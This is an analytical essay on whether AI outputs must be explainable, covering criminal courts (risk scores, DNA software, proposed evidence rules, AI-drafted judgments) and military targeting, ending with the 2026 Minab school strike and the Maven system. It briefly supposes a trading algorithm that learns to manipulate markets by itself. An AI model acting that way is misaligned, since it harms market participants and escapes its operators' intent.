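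In the court's defence, many decisions in criminal justice have depended on a judge's intuition or an official's usual practice, with no tested facts, as the justices pointed out. This supports using some risk score, but courts could have chosen a public one. Abrahamson would have gone further than her colleagues and required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. It's not clear how a judge could do that well when the state's highest court couldn't get anyone to explain the tool.

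### Access to the workings of evidence software

Courts have divided more sharply over software that produces evidence for a trial. Two of the main cases concern TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA samples that contain material from several people. It compares two hypotheses and reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

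A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he didn't. It doesn't mean that the odds are a million to one that he contributed. If two million people could equally well have left the DNA, the chance that it came from him is only about one in three. An error that made the ratio ten times too high would make that chance appear to be five in six. The error would be hard to notice, because nobody knows who really contributed to a crime scene sample.

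In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case, a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence access to TrueAllele's source code. The defendant's lawyers had asked for the code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use. Its developer objected that the code was a trade secret and that reading its roughly 170,000 lines would take years. The court held that a defendant who shows a specific need is entitled to the code, along with records of testing, bugs and changes, under an order that keeps them confidential.

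There is some evidence that access to a program's code is useful. When a federal judge ordered the release of the code for a DNA program from New York City's crime laboratory, a defence expert found that the program discarded some data in a way outsiders hadn't known about.

New York's highest court required less in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), another murder case. It upheld a conviction based partly on TrueAllele, although the defence had never seen the source code. The court found that validation studies were enough to show that scientists generally accepted the method. It also rejected the defendant's claim that he had a right to confront the source code as a witness. The program's developer had testified, and the defence had cross-examined him.

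The New Jersey court was deciding what the defence could see before a reliability hearing, whereas the New York court was deciding whether a trial judge had wrongly admitted the evidence. But their rulings also reflect the disagreement between Rudin and London over whether good test results can make up for not seeing how a system works. Validation on samples with known contributors gives an error rate for similar samples, but that rate may not apply to an unusual mixture from a crime scene. Reading the code can show whether the program does what its makers describe, though not how accurate it is.

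Both kinds of information matter, and *Pickett* seems to strike the better balance. The risk to a company's trade secrets from one expert bound by a confidentiality order is small compared with the risk of a murder conviction based on a bug. The larger obstacle is probably money, since many defendants can't pay someone to spend weeks reading code.

An order like the one in *Pickett* would accomplish less with a neural network. The code that runs a network is often short and ordinary, and the millions or billions of numbers learned in training determine how the network behaves. To test a face recognition system properly, a defence expert would need the trained model, to run other photographs through it and see how often it confuses people who look like the defendant.

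### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. An expert who relies on AI must meet these tests. It is less clear what happens when no expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button". In a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

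A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the Rule 702 tests to AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

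In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft instead of sending it forward. The new version would cover only artificial intelligence and require notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. Proskauer notes that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for more study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether such a rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rulemaking. As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force.

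Some commenters wanted courts to always require an expert. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, and that an AI system might one day validate itself. The new draft leans towards experts, but even they might not have to explain the output in the sense used here. An expert could describe how a face recognition system works in general and how it did in tests without knowing why it matched this face. The draft would mainly add a person whom the other side can question. LCJ, a lawyers' group, asks whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without such a person.

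Bellin would extend the hearsay rule instead. A witness generally can't repeat in court what another person told her, unless an exception applies, and he would treat an AI system's statements the same way. The committee considered hearsay a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. This objection partly supports Bellin, since hearsay law exists to deal with statements the other side can't test by questioning. His rule would also cover the officer with the ChatGPT answer, and no one would have to decide whether the answer resembles expert testimony. But the hearsay exceptions were designed for human speakers, and it isn't obvious that the same signs of reliability apply to AI systems.

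Neither approach would have helped Loomis, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. The federal rules don't apply to bail decisions either. American courts would therefore examine a DNA program or a face match much more closely than a risk score, even though all three can lead to prison. Most criminal cases also end in a guilty plea, so many defendants would never have a trial where they could challenge the software.

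### What European law requires

European law gives people a more direct right to an explanation, though mostly outside criminal cases. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet refused to reveal more about its method, citing trade secrets.

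In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is secret must show it to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

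This rule is better than the one in *Loomis*. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. The company also cannot decide for itself that its secrets outweigh the customer's rights. Information about what would have changed the result helps a lawyer decide which facts to check.

A true statement of this kind can still mislead. Suppose again that an opaque model scored Reyes mainly on his postcode. The company could truthfully report that his score would have been a point lower without the missed hearing, and leave out that it would have been four points lower with a different postcode. Whoever chooses which facts to vary has a lot of control over what the explanation reveals, so a court could reduce this problem by letting the defence choose them.

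The ruling also wouldn't apply to most criminal cases. The data protection regulation it interprets doesn't cover police and prosecutors when they process data to investigate or prosecute crimes, and the separate directive that does cover them doesn't include a matching right to information about a system's logic. The right is limited to automated decisions. The Court of Justice has held that a credit score can count as one if a lender draws strongly on it, but a score probably wouldn't count if a judge used it only as confirmation, as Loomis's judge said he did.

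The EU's AI Act is more relevant to courts. It classes as high-risk the systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Some police tools for judging evidence or the risk of reoffending also count, while purely clerical tools for courts don't. Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits is banned outright. Three of its articles bear on explanation:

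| Article | Who has to act | What they have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Developer | Make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. Supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help explain the output |
| 14 | Mainly the developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it |
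| 86 | Whoever uses the system, such as a court | On request, give an adversely affected person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

These duties, which the EU has postponed, are limited. Article 86 covers explanations of the decision, and only indirectly of the system's output. A court could tell Reyes that it detained him because he seemed likely to abscond, and that a risk score had counted against him. That would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the score was 8. Courts have yet to settle whether a "meaningful" explanation has to include this. The words "where applicable" in Article 13 also allow for systems without any features that explain their output. Developers still have to make such systems transparent enough to interpret, but the Act doesn't define how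 much is enough.

### When a language model writes the reasons

A risk score is only one input to a judgment, but a language model can write the entire judgment. Judgments consist largely of reasons, and a model can write plausible ones for either side. It can justify detaining Reyes by stressing the missed hearing and the pending charge, or justify releasing him by pointing out that his only conviction is an old one for shoplifting and that a text message might be enough to bring him to court. A judge who has already made up her mind can therefore get two polished pages supporting her decision, even if she would have struggled to write the reasons herself.

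Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 first impressions a judge forms are wrong. When she writes her own reasons, she finds that she can't justify 12 of those 20 and changes her mind, which leaves 8 bad judgments. If a model can produce respectable reasons for 18 of the 20, she may correct only 2, leaving 18 bad judgments. Appeal judges would also find these harder to spot, because clumsy reasoning is one of the signs they look for and the model's reasons read well.

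In a recent South African case, *FJL v TGO*, a judge was suspected of handing over too much of the work to AI. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes how two parents fought over whether their children should leave a private school for a cheaper public one. An acting judge ruled for the mother in a judgment with 11 errors, including wrong citations, incorrect quotations and a case that didn't exist. Three judges later heard an appeal over whether the children had to stay put in the meantime, and all three sided with the mother.

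One of them, Justice Ingrid Opperman, wrote a separate judgment about the errors. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. The South African constitution guarantees a fair hearing before a court, and she wrote that a judgment in which "the true decision-maker was a machine" would violate this right. She had her judgment forwarded to the Legal Practice Council, which will consider whether there was misconduct. Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) adds that she wants the judiciary to keep control over how courts develop, buy and use AI.

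In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin justices upheld the sentence because enough other factors supported it, whatever part the score had played. Opperman also cares about what caused the decision, so for her a sound result wouldn't save a judgment that a machine had really decided. Her comments weren't needed to settle the appeal, so they are more of a signal to later courts than a binding rule.

The rule would be hard to enforce. The acting judge came under suspicion only because of the errors. Milo mentions a similar case in Quebec, where the Superior Court reportedly set aside an arbitrator's award after invented citations suggested that he had delegated the decision to AI. A judge who delegates just as much but checks the citations would leave no such evidence. As models make fewer of these mistakes, courts will lose the main clue they have had.

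England and Wales also forbid judges to delegate decisions to AI. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* set out a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judges but does not replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine outcomes, assess evidence or displace a judge's reasoning. The judge must check and approve any AI-generated material and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off. Trials have concentrated on lower-risk work such as transcripts, summaries and chronologies.

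A judge can verify every sentence in a draft and still be swayed by it toward a particular result. Summaries aren't always low-risk either. If a chronology of Reyes's case lists the missed hearing but omits his stay in another county's jail, the omission more or less determines the outcome. The judge could catch it only by going back to the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. A provenance record linking each line to a page would make checking faster, but it wouldn't show what the model had left out.

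India's Supreme Court proposed a similar limit in June 2026. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid using AI to reach judgments, set sentences or assess whether a witness is credible. Another passage says that no court may reach an outcome through algorithmic decision-making "alone", which suggests that AI could still contribute. Most of the difficult cases will probably be those in which AI influences a decision without being the only basis for it.

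### The case for allowing more use

Rules like these can slow courts down, and delay does harm too. If Reyes waits an extra month for a hearing, he may spend it in jail. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales predicts that lawyers and judges will use AI in every aspect of their work, and that it will make justice quicker and its cost more proportionate. The Shenzhen system described earlier has reportedly made justice quicker already. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, accepts that AI is useful for managing and summarising large amounts of material but thinks judging should remain human.

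Judges have also long relied on other people's drafts. In 1999, as a trainee lawyer, Milo wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award, and the losing company went to court when it found out. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal sided with the arbitrator. The parties had agreed that he could have an assistant, and the deciding question was whether he had exercised his own judgment. One reason to treat a model differently from a trainee who follows instructions is that a good trainee may come back and say that the argument doesn't work. A model could do this too, but a judge in a hurry may not ask it to.

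AI drafts might give some defendants more reasons than they get now. Judges often decide bail in a few minutes and give their reasons in a sentence or two. A two-page draft that the judge had read and accepted would give the defence more to contest and an appeal court more to review. Judges would lose the discipline of writing their own reasons, but a one-sentence ruling requires little of it. This argument is much weaker for long judgments in serious cases, where judges already write careful reasons and an error can lead to years in prison.

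The American Arbitration Association has gone further than any of the courts above. According to Milo, it introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. The tool summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy. It then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises. The parties have consented to this process, while criminal defendants usually haven't. But the check on the summaries would suit courts well, whoever writes the judgment, because it lets both sides correct mistakes before the judge decides.

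Parties may not know when a judge has used AI. The English judiciary's original guidance, from December 2023, said that judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. This is sensible, since every losing party would otherwise have an incentive to attack the judge's notes. Experts get less protection, and Milo mentions an American court that ordered disclosure of the prompts an expert had used to select documents.

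As a compromise, courts could keep a confidential record of the prompts and drafts behind each judgment, and let an appeal court open it when a party shows a specific need, much as the court did with source code in *Pickett*. The record should include a few lines the judge wrote before seeing any draft, stating her decision and main reasons. She could also ask the model for the best judgment it can write for the other side, and explain in her own words why she rejects it. These steps would take perhaps half an hour in a contested case, which is too long for a parking fine but reasonable when the judge is deciding a prison sentence.

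## What must a commander understand before attacking a target proposed by AI?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires a commander to judge certain facts before she orders a strike. She doesn't have to publish her reasons beforehand, and the people she may kill have no lawyer to ask for them. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it but accepts much of what follows as customary law, which binds all states.

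None of these rules mentions AI, and experts are still working out how they apply to it. *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), from NUS CIL, a law centre in Singapore, describes a manual on the subject that the US Army's academy at West Point will be working on into 2027. The manual's editors are examining four main challenges, including opacity and explainability.

In a hypothetical case, a decision-support system flags a three-storey building in a contested town as an enemy command post, with 92% confidence. The building is actually the office of a radio taxi company, and families live upstairs. Colonel Holt, who has to decide whether to attack, sees the score, the location and a photograph. She doesn't see that the system relied on a large roof antenna, dozens of active phones, and cars that come and go all night.

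### Distinction

Article 48 requires armies to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military ones at all times. Under Article 52, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. So Holt has to judge what people are using the building for. If she is in doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a house, she must presume it is civilian.

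The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, and how much doubt a score of 92% leaves depends on what the score means. It could mean that 92 of every 100 buildings with this score are command posts, or that the system detects 92% of command posts, which is much less informative. Suppose a town has 10,000 buildings, 20 of them command posts, and the system also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 18 command posts and 100 other buildings, so a flagged building has only a 16% chance of being a command post. Holt needs to know which meaning applies. She could find out from test results, without any explanation of this particular output.

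The score also doesn't show which features the system checked. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the features that make something a lawful target from "proxy features" that only tend to accompany them. A uniform is a proxy, since soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to an army, not because of their clothes. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, a system may combine many weaker proxies. In Wolf's example, a person with nine suspicious features has a 90% chance of being a target, but adding one feature that suggests otherwise cuts this to 0.1%. A taxi sign over the door might do the same for Holt's building, but she can't tell from the score whether the system checked for one.

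### Proportionality

Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Holt has to estimate the harm and the advantage and then compare them, and the 92% is not an estimate of either.

Suppose the system also predicts four civilian deaths. If it got this number by counting phones at night, it missed the children, and it may have left out the taxi drivers because it classified them as enemy staff. Holt can't correct the estimate unless she knows how the system made it.

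The military advantage is even harder to compute. A command post directing tonight's assault matters more than one the enemy is about to abandon, and a post's importance can change within an hour. A system that only labelled the strike "proportionate" would hide all these judgments from the commander.

### Precautions

Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Holt therefore has to decide whether to investigate further, and a score alone doesn't show her what to check. If her screen had listed the antenna, the phones and the night traffic, she might have thought of taxis herself or asked someone who knows the town.

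On Wolf's reading, a precaution is "feasible" if its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military disadvantages. Suppose an extra day of surveillance would halve the number of mistaken targets. For every 100 buildings flagged, the delay would spare four if the system wrongly flags eight, but only half a building on average if it wrongly flags one. The law might then require the extra day with the less accurate system but not with the more accurate one.

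Reading an explanation can be a feasible precaution too. If Holt has an hour and the system can list its main factors, ignoring them would be hard to defend. If it can't list them, she has nothing to read, but Wolf argues that the duty to verify also covers earlier decisions, including the choice of method for classifying targets. This seems to imply that an army can breach the duty by choosing an opaque system when a readable one would work about as well and expose more mistakes. However, Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide on an attack, and an official who bought the software three years earlier may not be one of them.

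### Do these rules presuppose explanations?

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, thinks a commander must understand why the system proposed the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), he argues that the legality of a military action often depends on whether the explanation offered for it is true. He accepts that AI may be better than people at telling soldiers from civilians in straightforward cases. But a US Navy handbook requires an "honest determination", based on all the relevant available facts, of whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. Sullivan thinks a commander can hardly make one without knowing the basis for the system's output. On proportionality, he cites Germany's position that no abstract calculation of military advantage is possible. If an opaque system weighs military advantage against civilian harm, the commander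 may lose control of that judgment without knowing how much control she has lost. He also says a target is difficult to verify without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it.

That last point combines demands for a provenance record and an explanation. Holt could verify the target without the explanation, for instance by having a drone watch the front door. Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace all of a complex system's reasoning in the time available. He thinks it more realistic for the operator to ask whether the proposal looks right, or to test it against facts the system didn't have. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE describes an Israeli practice in which commanders start from evidence about the target rather than the model: the underlying sensor data, the timestamps on images and intercepted communications.

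The argument about proportionality also depends on what the system does. If it only flags buildings, its opacity makes it harder to judge what a building is, but Holt still weighs the harm against the military advantage.

Independent checks work only if Holt knows what evidence the system has already used. Suppose the 92% is accurate, so the odds that the building is a command post are 11.5 to 1. An analyst then finds an intercepted call that is five times as likely if the building is a command post as if it isn't. If the call is new evidence, the odds rise to 57.5 to 1, or about 98%. If the system had already counted it, the probability is still 92%, and Holt would be wrong to feel more confident. A provenance record would prevent this mistake by showing whether the system had used the call.

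### Can a well-tested opaque system be enough?

Officers already fire at radar contacts without understanding how radar processes an echo. The law judges them on what they could reasonably know. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared that feasibility depends on the circumstances and on "the information and means available at the time", according to the text published by WIPO, a UN agency. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* notes that the "reasonable commander" standard leaves significant room for judgment. An honest, reasonable mistake about a target isn't a violation, even if civilians die.

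A tested system that nobody can fully explain can sometimes provide reasonable grounds for an attack. Blank (2025) points out in *The Law of Armed Conflict* that armies already rely heavily on technology to assess proportionality and take precautions, and that these duties stay the same when the technology isn't available. This suggests that the legal test is the quality of the commander's judgment, whatever tools she uses.

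But the comparison with radar is too favorable to Holt's system. Radar echoes follow the same physics everywhere, so tests in one sea are a good guide to performance in another. The signs of a command post differ between towns, and the enemy may change or fake them. Radar also gives only measurements such as an object's position and speed, and the crew must work out what the object is. Holt's system does much of that identification before she sees the score.

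An officer also knows what information radar leaves out, such as airline timetables, so she can check a timetable and combine it with the radar reading. Suppose a local contact tells Holt that there is a taxi firm somewhere on the street. She should lower the 92% a lot unless the system already allowed for this, in which case she should leave it unchanged. She can't work out which to do from an overall error rate, however carefully the army measured it.

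The opposing view is that the law requires reliable means and human judgment, but no explanation of how a model works. Wood's claim that soldiers need to predict a system's behaviour, but not necessarily explain it, fits this view. Kwik and Van Engers (2021) provide some of the legal argument in *Algorithmic fog of war*. They find that the law of war neither explicitly bans opaque AI nor demands perfect accuracy. A commander needs a reasonable understanding of how a weapon will behave in the situation at hand, but they think it unrealistic to expect her to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake.

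They would put most of the work into design and testing, where engineers can learn how different inputs change the system's behaviour and tell users about its weaknesses. They cite the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its developers had paid too little attention to finding weaknesses during design, so the operators didn't know about them. Similarly, a US Army lawyer argues in *AI-Augmented Targeting and Reining in the Law of the Horse* that commanders may have to rely on machine outputs when they make a decision. Armies should therefore make sure beforehand that this reliance is justified, and commanders should still question an output when circumstances suggest it is wrong.

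However, Kwik and Van Engers also conclude that states can't meet their obligations with a fully opaque weapon, because nobody could foresee its behaviour well enough. They differ from Sullivan mainly over who must understand the weapon and when. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, likewise want designers to build in explainability from the start, and call models that nobody can question "ill-suited" to military decisions.

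Sullivan seems right about the kind of target in Holt's case but wrong about the law in general. The three rules require good grounds for the particular attack and some knowledge of when the system fails. A missile defence crew can get both from tests and training. When software infers from patterns of behaviour that a building or a person is a target, a commander seems to need to know at least the main factors behind the score and their sources to have good grounds, unless she has enough independent evidence to justify the strike without the score.

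### Decision support and autonomous weapons

With a decision-support system, Holt makes the legal decision after receiving the recommendation, so she can ask for the factors behind it, send a drone or wait a day. With an autonomous weapon, her last decision may be to activate it. She approves a type of target, an area and a length of time, and may never see the individual building before the weapon attacks it.

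A commander using an autonomous weapon has to anticipate its errors before launch, because she won't review each target. Suppose she sends an autonomous drone to attack command posts in a district with 300 civilian buildings and one real command post. If the drone wrongly flags 1% of civilian buildings, as in the earlier example, it will target about three of them on average. With decision support, she could reject those three herself, but with the autonomous drone she has to choose a different area, add restrictions or not launch.

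Explanations can't help Holt during such a mission because, as Wood points out, an unsupervised weapon has nobody there to read them. Explaining the weapon's decisions in advance doesn't work well either, since no one knows exactly what it will encounter. Armies also want autonomy most where the enemy jams communications, which is where she would be least able to call off an attack.

Holt can still use explanations before the launch. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests that operators could study them in simulations to learn which cues a weapon relies on. If a simulated drone kept attacking buildings because of their antennas, Holt would know not to use it near a taxi office or a radio station. Salmanowitz also suggests that a weapon could be designed to attack only if its own explanation meets certain criteria. This would be a useful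 safeguard if the explanations were faithful, but a weapon whose explanations were merely plausible could meet the criteria and still hit the wrong building.

The legal difference between the two kinds of system matters only to the extent that the person can reject a target. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that debates about machines replacing people overlook that most states use military AI in teams with humans. If Holt has twenty seconds per building and no way to query the score, she formally makes the decision but is in much the same position as someone who has activated an autonomous weapon. She may be worse informed, since nobody has asked her to set limits beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other things, states ensure that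 life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated" and that systems work at a speed and scale their users can handle.

### How investigators tell a mistake from recklessness

Suppose Holt approves the strike and 14 people die. States have to investigate possible violations, stop them from happening again and prosecute the most serious. The investigators need to know what she knew, what she could have found out and why she went ahead.

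The strike looks like a reasonable mistake if the records show that the army had tested the system in similar towns, that two separate sources supported the flag, and that Holt had the building watched for three hours. It looks reckless if the manual warned that the system confuses dispatch offices with command posts, the images were nine days old, and Holt approved the strike in twenty seconds although nothing was urgent. In both cases, investigators can judge her without an explanation of the model, but they need a record of what was on her screen, where the data came from, which warnings she had received and what checks she had time to make.

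Investigators need an explanation to find out why the system was wrong. The cause might be mislabelled training data, a broken sensor or an enemy who planted false signals, and each needs a different fix. If the army has kept the exact model and its inputs, investigators can run the case again with one thing changed. If the score falls from 92% to 35% without the antenna, for example, they know that the score depended heavily on the antenna, and this finding applies to every other unit using the system. They can't run this test if a newer version has replaced the model and nobody saved the old one.

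Opacity can also protect people from blame. Kwik and Van Engers explain that the International Criminal Court generally requires a defendant to have known that the crime would occur "in the ordinary course of events". Some legal systems require only that he knew of a risk and accepted it. Kwik and Van Engers think a user who had no idea how the system worked would not meet even this lower standard. They compare this with the case of an American trader convicted of using an algorithm to manipulate the market. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program designed to do this. If he had asked only for profit and the program had learned to manipulate the market by itself, intent would have been much harder to prove.

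This protection shouldn't be complete, because a commander who knows that nobody has tested the system in towns like this one, and that she can't check why it proposed the target, knows she is taking a risk. At the NUS CIL workshop, Mun-eon Park argued that a person who foresees possible unlawful harm and proceeds anyway may still be liable. But he thought intent would be much harder to prove when an autonomous system influences the decision, and suggested compensating victims when criminal liability is hard to establish.

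### The double black box

All of this assumes that investigators can see the records. The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for the use of opaque AI inside national security agencies that already work in secret. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she writes that outsiders can't see how officials reach their decisions, and that the officials can't fully understand how the AI contributed. Each problem makes the other worse. Secrecy keeps out independent experts who might find a flaw in the model, and the model's opacity makes it harder for the few people with clearance to judge whether an operation was lawful or who was at fault.

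In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Patel (2025) writes that government lawyers may struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Patel adds that members of Congress may not know that AI played a role in a strike that killed civilians, so they may not know which strikes to investigate.

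Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on its rules for covert action, including a duty to report to Congress. Patel supports more reporting but notes that those rules assume separate, identifiable operations, while a targeting system may produce outputs continuously. The law could address this by requiring a report whenever a strike on an AI-proposed target may have killed civilians. Patel also suggests publishing declassified summaries, as the US government has done with some secret surveillance court rulings.

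Courts deal with secrecy by letting an expert or a judge examine the material in confidence, as in *Pickett* and the Dun & Bradstreet case. Investigators with security clearance could do the same for strikes, but they would need to be independent of the commanders they investigate and have a reason to open a case. The survivor of the 2019 strike in Syria, whose account the US military rejected, had no way to find out what the software had detected in the vehicle.

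## Would explanations have caught known targeting errors?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System to plan its strikes, so the case is a good test of whether an explanation could have prevented a mistake. The evidence is incomplete because the Pentagon hasn't published its findings and most of what is known comes from anonymous officials.

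### How a school became a target

The building was once part of an Iranian naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers nearby disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the US military, still coded the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the old data to set the coordinates.

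One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. People reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late.

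The pace of the campaign made it less likely that anyone would catch the error. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by China's state news agency, describes heavy pressure from Pentagon leaders to supply targets quickly. Analysts first updated the data on the most threatening targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and many lower-priority targets, including the school, still had old data when the war began.

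It made sense to start with the launchers, which move and can shoot back. But commanders could have left the unchecked buildings off the first day's list.

Estimates of the death toll vary. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) puts the number of children at 123, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. In July, AP (2026) reported that there was still no complete list of the dead.

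A UN fact-finding mission reported on the strike in September. According to *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), the mission found that the attack was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target, and concluded that the United States had committed war crimes. Rona thinks the mission could have argued this more convincingly.

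The Pentagon has been slower to release its own report. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. In October, International Business Times UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported that officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased.

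The secrecy may also have kept other officers from learning from the mistake. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

### Was AI to blame?

Early reports mostly blamed people. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The newspaper compared it to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people and did not involve AI. The CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency.

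Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with former military officials and others. The compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command built over decades, and people would normally have reviewed it again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Comparing old and new images would have revealed the walls and the separate entrance, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

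Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings in some detail, though its headline overstates them. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official with that job reviewed the site. With Maven, staff compiled and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

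Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed.

These accounts are compatible, because the false entry was years old and would have been in the database without Maven, and overreliance on AI could explain why nobody caught it in time. Bloomberg's sources could draw on six more months of investigation, so they deserve more weight on the role of overreliance, but officers who skipped a check also have a reason to say they trusted the software.

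Other reporting suggests that commanders didn't need the software to learn that the data were old. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about the data. According to Common Dreams, they received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency".

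It is also unclear how much the language model in Maven mattered. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times says Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school.

### What each kind of "why" would have shown

What follows is inference, since nobody outside the US government knows what was on the officers' screens.

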